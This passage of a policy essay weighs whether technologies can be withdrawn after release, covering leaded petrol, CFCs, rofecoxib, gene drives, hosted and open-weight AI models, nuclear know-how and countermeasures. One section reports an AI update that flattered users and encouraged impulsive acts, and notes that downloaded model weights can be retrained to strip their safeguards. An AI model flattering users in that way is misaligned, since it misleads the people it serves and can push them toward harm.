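Regulators also needed a way to find what they were withdrawing. Pharmacists keep records of prescriptions, and a cheap test could detect Cry9C in a truckload of maize that looked like any other. Monitoring stations tracked CFCs worldwide, and after the global phase-out they detected CFC-11 emissions that no country had reported. Scientists traced at least half of these emissions to one region. Emissions then fell substantially, though NOAA says the uncertainties are too large to know whether all the unexpected emissions have ended. *Delay in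 recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* uses simulations to show that ozone recovery would be delayed by about two years if the gas came from new foam production that took ten years to eliminate. The effect on ozone up to then had been very small. The running cost c should include policing, which has to be paid for long after legal production ends if the substance is long-lived.

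Substitutes did the most to limit the harm from withdrawals. Doctors could prescribe other painkillers, and farmers could plant other maize. Refrigerator makers moved from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which damage ozone less, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which hardly affect it. The harm from a withdrawal also includes any harm the substitute does. HFCs, for example, are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

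The decisive substitute for leaded petrol arrived because of smog rather than lead's own harms. American car makers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to meet limits on smog, and lead ruins the catalyst. They then needed unleaded petrol on sale everywhere, which gave an industry that had promoted lead a reason to want it withdrawn.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) argued that societies face a dilemma in controlling technologies. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms well enough to know what to change. By the time the harms are plain, the technology is so embedded in the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as a conflict between the conditions for knowledge and the conditions for control, because the effects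 appear only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build other things around it.

When a technology is released to learn about its harms, wider use makes a harm easier to discover, as in Gans's model, but harder to undo. Suppose that in the example, where the chance of harm is 0.2 and withdrawal costs nothing, the government's chance of being able to withdraw the technology falls linearly from 1 after a tiny release to 0 after a full one. The expected value of a first release at scale x is then 2 + 2x + 6x(1 − x), the same expression as for an irreversible release. The best scale is therefore again two-thirds of users, with an expected value of 4.67, compared with 10 for a release that the government can always withdraw.

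CFCs fit the dilemma best of the four cases. For more than forty years the gases looked unusually safe because they were neither toxic nor flammable, and by 1974 whole industries relied on them. Governments still ended production, so late control was expensive but possible, although they could not remove the gas already in the air.

The other cases fit the dilemma less well. Doubts about StarLink preceded its release, and the mistake was to assume that farmers and grain handlers would keep animal feed apart from food. Evidence that rofecoxib was harmful emerged within about eighteen months, and the drug remained technically easy to withdraw. Leaded petrol contradicts the first half of the dilemma, because public health experts warned against it in the 1920s, when few cars depended on it. It could still have been withdrawn fairly easily, but people did not act on the warnings. Four cases cannot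 refute a claim about technologies in general, but they suggest that entrenchment delays action most when the evidence is open to dispute.

Collingridge expected prediction to fail and looked for ways to decide under ignorance, when people do not even know which outcomes are possible. He advised favouring decisions that are reversible, corrigible (mistakes come to light early and cost little to fix) and flexible (other options stay open). He traced inflexibility to sources including entrenchment, competition, long lead times and large scale. A technology made of small units that can be built and replaced quickly is therefore easier to control than one that needs huge plants and takes a decade to construct. Keeping a rival technology in production, even at some expense, also helps by ensuring that a substitute is available. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling review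 these ideas critically in light of later concerns about responsibility and accountability in innovation.

Most of this advice amounts to spending money before a release to lower L. In the example, lowering L by one unit adds 0.2 to the value of releasing now, so it is worth spending up to 0.2 per unit of reduction to make a product easier to trace or to keep a substitute available.

### Why a government may not use a reversal that would work

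Governments are sometimes right to leave a technology in use, because withdrawing it can do more harm than good. Their inaction is a problem when the benefits of withdrawal would outweigh the harm.

Withdrawal can be difficult because industries depend on a product. By the 1960s American engine makers had built high-compression engines around leaded petrol and refiners had built their plants to supply it, so a sudden ban would have disrupted both industries. Users may also value a harmful product. In February 2005 an FDA advisory panel voted 17 to 15 that rofecoxib could return to the market, partly because some patients found that nothing else relieved their pain, but Merck never brought it back.

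Organised interests also affect how quickly a product is withdrawn. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake usually organises better than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Merck sold about $2.5 billion of rofecoxib in 2003. Each user bore an additional risk of perhaps one or two in a hundred, and most of those who had heart attacks could not tell whether the drug was to blame. With StarLink maize, the organised interests favoured withdrawal. It earned its developer little, while food companies and maize exporters stood to lose a great deal if it stayed in the grain supply. It was gone from the fields within a season, although nobody had confirmed that it had made anyone ill. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention tested the blood of people who reported reactions and found no evidence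 that StarLink's Cry9C protein had caused them. The speed of a withdrawal can thus depend more on who loses from the product than on how much harm it does.

Interested parties can also prolong doubt about the evidence. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* describes an article on Merck's Advantage trial of rofecoxib that left out some deaths. Its first author, Jeffrey Lisse, said that Merck had written the initial draft and sent it to him for editing. Spontaneous reports from doctors and patients did little to settle the matter, since by one estimate they miss more than 90 per cent of serious drug reactions. *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS* summarises a later independent study of 8,143 cases of serious heart disease. The study found the odds 59 per cent higher for patients on rofecoxib than for those on celecoxib, a similar drug, and more than three times as high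 at high doses. The odds for naproxen users were 14 per cent higher than for people who had stopped taking such painkillers long before, which does not support the idea that naproxen protected the heart.

Doubt about harm should delay withdrawal less than it does. In the example, withdrawal that costs nothing is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds one in four, far short of proof. If withdrawal costs 10 per period, the threshold rises to one in two. After VIGOR, someone who thought the naproxen explanation as likely as not would still have put the chance that rofecoxib damaged hearts at about half. Whether that justified withdrawal depends on the value of protecting patients' stomachs. But a regulator who waits for near certainty gives manufacturers a reason to keep the question unresolved.

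### What an unused reversal is worth

Let u be the probability that a government withdraws a harmful technology once it has the evidence. In the example, the option to withdraw then adds u × 0.2 × (30 − L) to the value of release, rather than 0.2 × (30 − L). The table assumes that withdrawal, when it happens, is complete and free (L = 0) and that the two periods count equally. The third column is for learning by waiting, and the last is for learning by release.

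| Chance that the government acts (u) | Value of the option, chance of harm 0.2 | Release now, chance of harm 0.2 (waiting is worth 8) | Release in order to learn, chance of harm 0.3 (a pause is worth 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| 67% | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 4 | −4 |

A government that acts on bad news only half the time should wait, even if it could undo the release perfectly. If its best reversal leaves an L of 5, it needs to be at least 80 per cent likely to use that reversal. Releasing a doubtful technology to learn about it is worthwhile only if u is above 44 per cent.

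Withdrawing a dangerous product late can be as bad as never withdrawing it. With the example's odds, the gain from releasing early is 2, and the expected harm while a dangerous product stays in use is 6 for each period of delay. The government therefore has to finish the withdrawal within a third of the time it took to discover the harm, or the expected harm will exceed the gain. This limit is the same however long the technology would otherwise have stayed in use. Rofecoxib had been on sale for about eighteen months when the VIGOR results appeared, so the limit would have been six months, but Merck took nearly four years to withdraw it. For leaded petrol, counting from the deaths of 1924, the limit would have been about seven months.

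## Can organisms that spread, or information that can be copied, be taken back?

Organisms that spread and information that can be copied can usually be taken back only in part, because stopping the original producer does not stop the supply. A gene drive multiplies in wild animals on its own, and people can keep copying a computer file or sharing a weapon design indefinitely. How much harm remains after the best reversal depends largely on what people need to use the copies and how soon someone else would have released the same thing.

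### How a gene drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on one at random, so if scientists insert a new gene into one chromosome of a pair, about half the offspring inherit it. A gene drive is a genetic element that more than half the offspring inherit. The usual kind, which *Global Governing Bodies* describes in a discussion of how to regulate it in mosquitoes, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The drive carries instructions for Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, and for a guide molecule that directs the cut. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, Cas9 cuts the ordinary version of the gene on the partner chromosome, and the cell repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap. Nearly all the offspring then inherit the drive, and the process repeats in them. More than 95 per cent of offspring inherited the first drives in malaria mosquitoes,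 according to *Advances in population-based interventions to control falciparum malaria* (2025).

Sometimes the cell rejoins the cut ends without copying the drive, which usually leaves a mutation that Cas9 can no longer cut. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, write P for the chance of a successful copy and f for a carrier's reproductive success relative to a wild animal's. A rare drive tends to spread if

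f × (1 + P) > 1

Without copying, P is 0, and a gene that harms its carriers dies out. Published gene drives typically had a P between 0.37 and 0.99, so even the weakest would still spread if it cut its carriers' reproduction by a quarter.

This makes a great difference to withdrawal. Suppose that a gene lowers reproduction by 10 per cent. If it is an ordinary engineered gene, its frequency falls to a tenth of the starting level in about 22 generations, and nobody has to do anything. If it is a drive with a P of 0.5, it becomes 35 per cent more common in each generation while it is rare, and goes from one in a million to one in ten in about 38 generations. (The arithmetic is not from the paper.)

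Chance can eliminate a rare gene in a small population, so Noble and colleagues also ran simulations. They released 15 drive-carrying animals into a population of 500, with P at 0.15, 0.5 and 0.9. In all three cases the drive altered most of the population on average, either by spreading or by leaving behind mutations that resist it. With P at 0.5, ten animals were almost always enough for the drive to take hold. Large families make small releases somewhat safer, and by their estimate seven malaria mosquitoes have roughly the effect of one animal in the basic model. They also simulated five linked populations of 100 animals each, releasing 15 carriers into one of them. With one migrant every two generations, a moderately efficient drive was almost certain to reach another population.

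Resistance did little to prevent the drive from spreading. Its average peak stayed above 10 per cent unless more than half the population was resistant from the start. *CRISPR technologies for the control and study of malaria-transmitting anopheline mosquitoes* (2025) describes a cage test in which a drive reached 97 per cent of the gene copies before resistant versions displaced it.

These models cover only drives that alter a population. A drive that suppresses a population, for instance by making females sterile, might wipe out its local hosts before it could reach other populations. A drive can also spread irreversibly without doing irreversible harm. Noble and colleagues think most laboratory drives are unlikely to change an ecosystem. They stress the danger that an unauthorised release would turn the public against drives that could prevent malaria.

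The models do weaken the case for field trials. A small trial can be almost as good as a pause only if it stays small. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.3, only a release would reveal the harm, and nobody can undo the release. A trial that stays contained is then worth 7, and one that escapes is worth −4, the same as an irreversible release to everyone. The trial is worth running only if the chance of escape is below 64 per cent. If the probability of harm is 0.5, the limit falls to 20 per cent. Noble and colleagues' migration results suggest that a self-propagating drive's chance of escape would often exceed both limits unless the trial site were extremely isolated.

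### Drives that limit themselves

Biologists have therefore designed drives that should run down or stay in one place. *Reflection on the Challenges, Accomplishments, and New Frontiers of Gene Drives* describes two. A split drive keeps its parts at separate places in the genome, so offspring often inherit only some of the parts it needs to work. A daisy drive, which was still hypothetical when the review appeared, is a chain of elements in which each one copies the next and nothing copies the first. As the first element dies out, the rest lose their advantage in turn.

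Toxin–antidote drives, by contrast, cut a gene that the animal needs to survive and carry a working replacement. Offspring that inherit only broken versions of the gene die unless they also inherit the drive, so the drive's share of the population grows. While the drive is rare, few animals die this way and the drive gains little, so a few escaped animals are much less likely to start an invasion.

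Xu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Confinement Considerations for CRISPR Toxin‐Antidote Gene Drive Systems*, modelled three such designs in populations spread over space. Two of them could usually spread through connected populations, or from a single release if it was large enough, but a narrow migration corridor or a steep enough rise in population density could stop them. The third, which places two drives at one site in the genome, did not spread beyond the release area and often retreated when wild animals moved in. This design comes closest to a release that reverses itself. The other two are confined only where the landscape stops them, so biologists would have to know the landscape well before relying on it.

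A confined drive that retreats needs larger releases, and probably repeated ones, to protect the same area, so its benefit b is smaller or its running cost higher. Noble and colleagues conclude that self-propagating drives suit purposes such as malaria prevention, where the aim is to change every wild population of a species. For that purpose, the drive's ability to spread on its own provides the benefit and also makes the release hard to undo.

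### What a reversal drive leaves behind

Several teams have built genetic elements to stop a gene drive that has already spread. One type, the e-CHACR, carries guide molecules but no Cas9. It uses the drive's Cas9 to copy itself and destroy the drive's Cas9 gene. *Gene drives* (2024), a review of their use against malaria, reports that e-CHACRs inactivated Cas9 in fruit flies with more than 99 per cent efficiency within ten generations. *Genetic Approaches for Controlling CRISPR-based Autonomous Homing Gene Drives* (2022) notes that e-CHACRs worked in cages over several generations but did not delete the original drive. Another type, the ERACR, cuts on either side of the drive and replaces it, though it occasionally recombines with the drive's sequence.

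The most developed method of stopping a gene drive in mosquitoes uses AcrIIA4, a protein that blocks Cas9 and comes from a virus that infects bacteria. *A genetically encoded anti-CRISPR protein constrains gene drive spread* (2021) reports that a single release of males carrying this "anti-drive" stopped a highly effective suppression drive and kept a caged population from collapsing. According to *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* (2022), populations in cages with only the drive crashed after six generations, while in cages that also had the anti-drive, the two settled into a stable balance. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (2024) repeated the test in larger cages with mosquitoes of different ages, and the anti-drive worked again.

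A simpler proposal is to release animals with an altered target site that the drive cannot cut. *Can a Population Targeted by a CRISPR-Based Homing Gene Drive Be Rescued?* (2020) warns that these animals would do little against a drive that barely reduces its carriers' fitness, because resistance would then give them hardly any advantage.

| Method | Evidence | What remains if it works |
|---|---|---|
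| e-CHACR, which disables the drive's Cas9 | Fruit flies in cages, over 99% within ten generations | The disabled drive and the e-CHACR itself |
| ERACR, which replaces the drive | Fruit flies | The ERACR, sometimes mixed with pieces of the drive |
| Anti-CRISPR protein, which blocks Cas9 | Malaria mosquitoes in cages, 2021 and 2024 | Both the drive and the anti-drive |
| Animals resistant to the drive | Models | A population in which every animal is resistant |

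None of these methods returns the population to its original state. *Driving down malaria transmission with engineered gene drives* suggests that some reversal elements would disappear once they had no drive left to target, because they would then be inherited normally. This would be slow if the element did little harm to its carriers. If it reduced their fitness by 1 per cent, it would take about 229 generations to fall to a tenth of its starting frequency. If every animal carried the element, no wild version would remain to replace it.

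The European Food Safety Authority's *Adequacy and sufficiency evaluation of existing EFSA guidelines* (2020) warns that even if a reversal drive removed the trait, it might not repair the ecological effects the first drive had already caused. For example, predators that had lost their prey for several years might not recover when the prey did.

Speed matters more in reversing a gene drive than in recalling most products. The 2025 malaria review reports that a suppression drive aimed at *doublesex*, a gene that controls sexual development, collapsed caged mosquito populations in 7 to 11 generations, and that large cages gave the same result. A reversal that takes ten generations would arrive when the population was almost gone. This comparison is rough because the e-CHACR tests used a different species, but methods that depend on the drive's own Cas9 can copy themselves only where the drive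 already is, so they can't get ahead of it. The anti-CRISPR protein does not have this limit, but it doesn't copy itself, so people would have to breed and release enough mosquitoes carrying it to cover the drive's range.

The protein also blocks Cas9 from any drive, so a population that carried it widely would probably resist an improved Cas9 drive too. The government would then lose much of its option to release a better version later.

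The evidence on gene drives comes from cage experiments and models. As of 2025, no one had tested a drive in a more realistic setting than a large cage, and basic work on suppression drives continues at a smaller scale. In 2026, *Assessing target genes for homing suppression gene drive* described tests of three target genes in five cages of 329 to 2,000 fruit flies. Wild mosquito populations are much larger and mix unevenly, so planners should treat the p and s of any reversal drive as little more than guesses.

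### Hosted models and downloadable weights

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. A company can keep the weights on its own computers and let people use the model over the internet (a hosted model), or publish the weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model).

Providers can withdraw hosted models quickly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI finished distributing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. If a period in the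 example is a year, a withdrawal that reaches every user in a day gives an L of about 0.08.

Learning from the release mattered in this case because OpenAI's automated tests had looked good and users in a small trial had liked the update. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The US government forced the other withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5.21 p.m., the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals because officials had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable the model for all customers to comply. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to the newsletter *Grounded*, requests to the model were failing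 by 9.59 that evening and users were being directed to an older one. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, confirmed that access had returned worldwide.

The Fable 5 withdrawal may have been a false alarm. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and it did add a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. But mistaken withdrawals of hosted models are easy to correct, and customers lost the use of Fable 5 for less than three weeks.

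*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o update with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published. People were downloading it from the website Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not recall those copies. People who have a model's weights can also remove its built-in safeguards with enough further training, so those safeguards do not solve the problem.

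After a release, hosting companies can still stop running a dangerous model, and Casper and colleagues accept that this can make it much less accessible. But s, the share of harm stopped, could be smaller than the share of people who lose access, because those who mean to do harm have the strongest reason to keep a copy. The need for expensive hardware offers less protection over time. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in *Open-weight models* that models that fit on consumer hardware lag frontier performance by a year or less.

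Permanence also benefits users. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists as one advantage of open weights that no provider can change or discontinue them. Businesses that had built on Fable 5 did not have this protection in June 2026.

### How much a release brings forward

Copies of a model's weights may last forever, but releasing them causes extra harm only until someone else would have released an equally capable model. If others would soon have matched the release, it only brings the harm and the benefits forward by the same amount.

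Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 open models have trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index of general capability. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. For cyber capabilities, which matter more for misuse, Epoch put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI's tests in summer 2026 gave four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, though AISI warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

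These estimates can be put into the example. Suppose that others will release an equal model after M months whatever anyone learns, and that research during a pause would reveal any harm after R months. By pausing, the government gives up the average yield, 10 − 40μ per period, for R months. In return it avoids an expected loss of 30μ per period, but only for the M − R months between its own discovery and the others' release. Pausing is therefore better than releasing at once only if

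R < 3μM / (1 − μ)

| Months until others release an equal model (M) | Longest useful research time, μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (Epoch AI's general estimate) | 1.3 months | 3 months | 3.8 months |
| 6.5 (its cyber estimate) | 2.2 months | 4.9 months | 6.2 months |
| 8 (twice the general estimate) | 2.7 months | 6 months | 7.6 months |

With the original odds and a four-month gap, a closed-model developer considering publishing its weights should pause only if research would reveal the harm within three months. If the probability of harm is above one in four, holding back is always better, but the benefit still ends after M months.

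The four-month figure suits a developer at the frontier but overstates M for a company whose rivals already publish similar models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. Epoch AI scores them at 149.9 and 151.6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. If Moonshot had kept its model private, people could still have downloaded GLM-5.1, which is nearly as capable.

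A similar comparison applies to withdrawals. Suspending a hosted model removes little of the danger if people can download another that finds the same software flaws. Anthropic's tests included Kimi K2.7, the successor to Kimi K2.6.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers compare every new model with what is already available. A model that only repeats cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk, but most current evaluations do not make this comparison systematically. The framework also cautions that a comparison on the day of release is not enough, since people may later modify the model to do more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that small increases in risk accumulate. If fifteen releases each raise the risk by 5 per cent, the risk doubles, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution minor.

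M also depends partly on the developers' own choices. Each may reason that the others will publish anyway, and the gap stays at four months because they all act on this reasoning. If a government could hold back every developer at once, M would be much longer and the case for pausing stronger. Published weights may also help rivals build their next models. One release would then bring later ones forward, and the simple calculation would understate its effect.

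### Can nuclear weapons be uninvented?

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) disputed the common objection to nuclear disarmament that the bomb cannot be uninvented. They argued that designing a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and pass on by working together. If design stopped and no new generation learned the craft, then "in an important (though qualified) sense nuclear weapons will have been uninvented". A state that later wanted them would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

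The argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of both. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has written down, and that perhaps nobody can write down.

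The evidence includes weapon designers' recollections and the history of how the bomb spread. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi write that the physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be making enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

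The British nuclear weapons programme gives some support to the same conclusion. Although scientists who had worked at Los Alamos took part, more than five years passed between the government's decision in January 1947 and the first test in October 1952. However, Britain also had to produce its own plutonium, and it is unclear how much of the time went on relearning the design.

One objection is that the skill may survive without full practice. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 but kept its laboratories. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied them, describes their attempts to train new scientists through simulated testing. His account also supports MacKenzie and Spinardi, because he found that replacing an epoxy in an ageing weapon could alarm designers, who were no longer sure the weapon would work. In any case, laboratories that maintain weapons and train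 successors do not meet the condition for uninvention.

Tacit skill may also not be the main obstacle. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a state needs to build a bomb, including enriched uranium or plutonium, scientists and engineers of several kinds, processing plants, computing power, money, and institutions able to manage a huge construction project. A state with all of these can probably rebuild the missing skill, and it would have advantages that Los Alamos lacked, such as knowing that a bomb is possible and having far better computers. Some designs also need less skill than others. For example, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having fully tested the design.

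Despite these objections, uninvention would still lengthen the time between a decision to build nuclear weapons and a working bomb, which gives other states time to respond, though it would not make the weapons impossible. But the reversal is slow. Suppose that the later period is 50 years and that the skill fades only after 30, when the last experienced designers have retired. Then t is 0.6 and L is at least 18, well above the limit of 10 that would justify an early release in the example. If even one state continues to design weapons, the skill does not fade there.

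Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument beyond skill by treating a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and disarmament as unmaking that system. A disarming state wants its disarmament to be hard to reverse, because making a return to weapons slow and expensive reassures its neighbours. A firm that sells its machines, by contrast, would like to be able to buy them back cheaply if the market recovers.

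### Knowledge that needs little practice

The argument for uninvention does not apply when people can write down everything that matters. The knowledge then survives even if nobody keeps practising it, and a file copied today will work just as well in fifty years. A computer program that exploits a software flaw comes close to this case. It becomes harmless only when people stop using the flawed software.

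Model weights are an unusual case because they separate two properties that the definitions treat as going together. Most of what a model has learned resembles tacit knowledge, in that nobody can state it in words or rules. But anyone who has the weights can copy them exactly, and the ability they contain does not decline with disuse. If copies exist elsewhere, deleting a model from its developer's computers would therefore not eliminate that ability in the way that the retirement of a generation of bomb designers could eliminate theirs.

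Building a gene drive takes trained people and a laboratory, and the skill to do it could fade. A released drive spreads without either, so restricting expertise can prevent new drives but cannot stop one already released.

Before deciding whether to publish a risky method, a scientist can partly find out which kind of knowledge it involves by giving competent outsiders written instructions for a harmless equivalent and seeing whether they can repeat the work without help. If they can, L is near its maximum for as long as the method remains useful, unless others were about to publish it anyway. If they can't, publishing the instructions alone releases less than it seems to, and teaching the method in person may release more than publishing it.

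## When does a countermeasure do the work of a reversal?

A countermeasure does the work of a reversal when it is very likely to arrive in time, removes most of the later loss and keeps working, even in the worst cases. Countermeasures matter most for technologies that nobody can take back, such as a file that thousands of people have copied.

### Blocking harm and living with it

A recall removes a technology, so in the example it ends both the benefit of 10 and the damage of 40. A countermeasure leaves the technology in use and keeps the benefit. Some countermeasures, such as spam filters, block harm before it reaches anyone. Others help people cope with harm that still happens, such as backups for a firm whose files have been destroyed.

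Compensation is less useful than it looks because it moves part of the loss from the victims to whoever pays them. The total loss, L, falls only if the victims need the money more than the payers do, or use it to avoid further losses, for instance by retraining for another job.

A countermeasure can match a complete recall without blocking all the damage, because the benefit continues. If it blocks three-quarters of the damage, the damage falls from 40 to 10, the benefit just offsets it, and L is 0. If it blocks half, the damage falls to 20 and L is 10. If it blocks more than three-quarters, even the harmful version of the technology is worth having. But this is no extra reason to release early if the countermeasure would also have appeared during a pause, because a government that waited could release the technology then and get the same gain.

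### How good a countermeasure has to be

Suppose that the release is otherwise irreversible, and that time alone reveals the harm. A countermeasure arrives by the second period with probability p and, if it arrives, removes a share k of the later loss. Then

L = 30 × (1 − pk)

The release rule limits L to 10 when the two periods count equally, so pk must exceed two-thirds. When the future counts five times as much, the limit is 2 and pk must exceed 93 per cent. If p and k are equal, each must be at least 82 per cent in the first case and 97 per cent in the second.

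A countermeasure that is ready before the release is more valuable because it also reduces d, the damage in the first period. The table gives the share of the damage of 40 that a countermeasure must block to make immediate release as good as waiting.

| When the countermeasure works | Share it must block, δ = 1 | Share it must block, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| From the day of release | 25% | 58% |
| Certain to work from the second period | 50% | 70% |
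| 95% likely to work from the second period | 53% | 74% |
| 80% likely to work from the second period | 63% | No share is enough |

When the periods count equally, a defence ready in advance needs to block only half as much as one that comes later. The advantage is smaller when the future counts for more, because the first period is then a smaller part of the total. An advance defence also has to be paid for before anyone knows whether the technology is harmful, and in the example it turns out to be unnecessary four times in five.

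### What the sum leaves out

Many defences need continual spending, which adds to L as it did for recalls. If the running cost c is 1, a tenth of the technology's benefit, the required pk rises from 67 to 70 per cent when the periods count equally, and from 93 to 97 per cent when the future counts five times as much. If c is 2 and the future counts five times as much, even a perfect defence only breaks even.

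Defences also become less effective when attackers learn to get round them or bacteria evolve resistance to a drug. Suppose a defence starts perfect but loses a tenth of its remaining effect in each period. Over five periods it removes 82 per cent of the loss on average, well short of 93 per cent. To hold k steady, someone has to keep improving the defence for as long as the technology remains in use.

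Uneven protection matters more against attackers than against accidents. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 firms install a defence. If accidents strike firms at random, the defence prevents 90 per cent of the harm. But if criminals have time to attack 100 firms a year and can tell which ones are unprotected, they can attack those 100, and the defence prevents none of the harm. The share of people a defence covers is therefore a poor guide to k when attackers choose their victims.

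The most serious omission is the possibility that a countermeasure is most likely to fail when the harm is worst. Suppose the damage is 20 in nine harmful cases out of ten and 220 in the tenth, so the average is still 40. The net losses are then 10 and 210. A countermeasure that works perfectly in the mild cases and not at all in the severe one works 90 per cent of the time, but L is 21, so it removes only 30 per cent of the expected loss. A planner who multiplied 30 by the 10 per cent failure rate would have put L at 3. Tests are likely to encourage this mistake, since people can usually test a defence only against mild harms.

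### How quickly defences reach users

Software patches are a favourable case for countermeasures because they cost nothing to copy and most users can install them from the internet. Yet the telecoms company Verizon reported in its 2024 study of data breaches that, after patches became available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. About 8 per cent were still unfixed after a year. Mass attempts to exploit such flaws typically appeared within five days.

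If the share of open flaws fell smoothly between those dates, the average flaw stayed open for roughly a third of the first year. If the later period in the example is a year, this delay alone would put L at about 10, the most a government can accept when the periods count equally. The real loss could be higher, because attackers concentrate on the early weeks, when most users are exposed.

The WannaCry worm shows what can happen in that interval. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw the worm exploited. The worm struck 59 days later, on 12 May. The patch worked, but many people had not installed it, and the worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

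One response is to give defenders a head start. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos, let organisations that maintain important software find and repair flaws before others had a comparable tool. Anthropic said at the launch that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, more than 99 per cent of which were still unpatched. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show that attacks have become rarer, but they suggest that a model can find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

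The value of the head start depends on how long it lasts. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which gives a rough figure for this. That is longer than the 55 days organisations take to fix half of the known flaws, but the 55 days begin only once somebody has written a patch. It is also too short to protect users who still have not installed a patch after a year.

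### Proposals to develop defences first

Several authors have argued that people should develop defences before the technologies that make them necessary. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. He applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the example, following this approach means trying to move from the lower rows of the table to the top one.

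Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish between safety technologies, which modify the risky technology; defensive technologies, which reduce its risks without modifying it; and substitutes, which provide similar benefits with less risk. They present the approach as one way to generate policy options for governments to weigh against other considerations, and they think it can help even after a harmful technology has spread widely. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument.

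The differences between these technologies affect d and L. A safety technology has to be part of the product at release, because nobody can add it to copies that other people already have. Anders Sandberg, who worked on the 2022 paper, gives an example in a chapter also called *Differential Technology Development*. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorised use. Parts of the military resented them, and the codes may have been set to all zeros for years. A defensive technology can come later and does not need the cooperation of the people who use the risky one. Substitutes reduce L in a different way, by making the original cheaper to withdraw.

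Encryption is one of the clearer cases. A large enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption in current use, and cryptographers are replacing it before one exists. The replacement will immediately protect new messages, but not those that someone has already intercepted and stored. Each year of delay in replacing the encryption therefore adds to a loss that no later countermeasure can reduce.

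Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version called defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. His 10,000-word essay responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). His follow-up, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), describes a growing group of people working on biological, physical, cyber and information defence. The news site ChainCatcher (2025) reports that the follow-up also goes beyond defence, proposing legal liability for AI users, deployers and developers, and a "soft pause" mechanism that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

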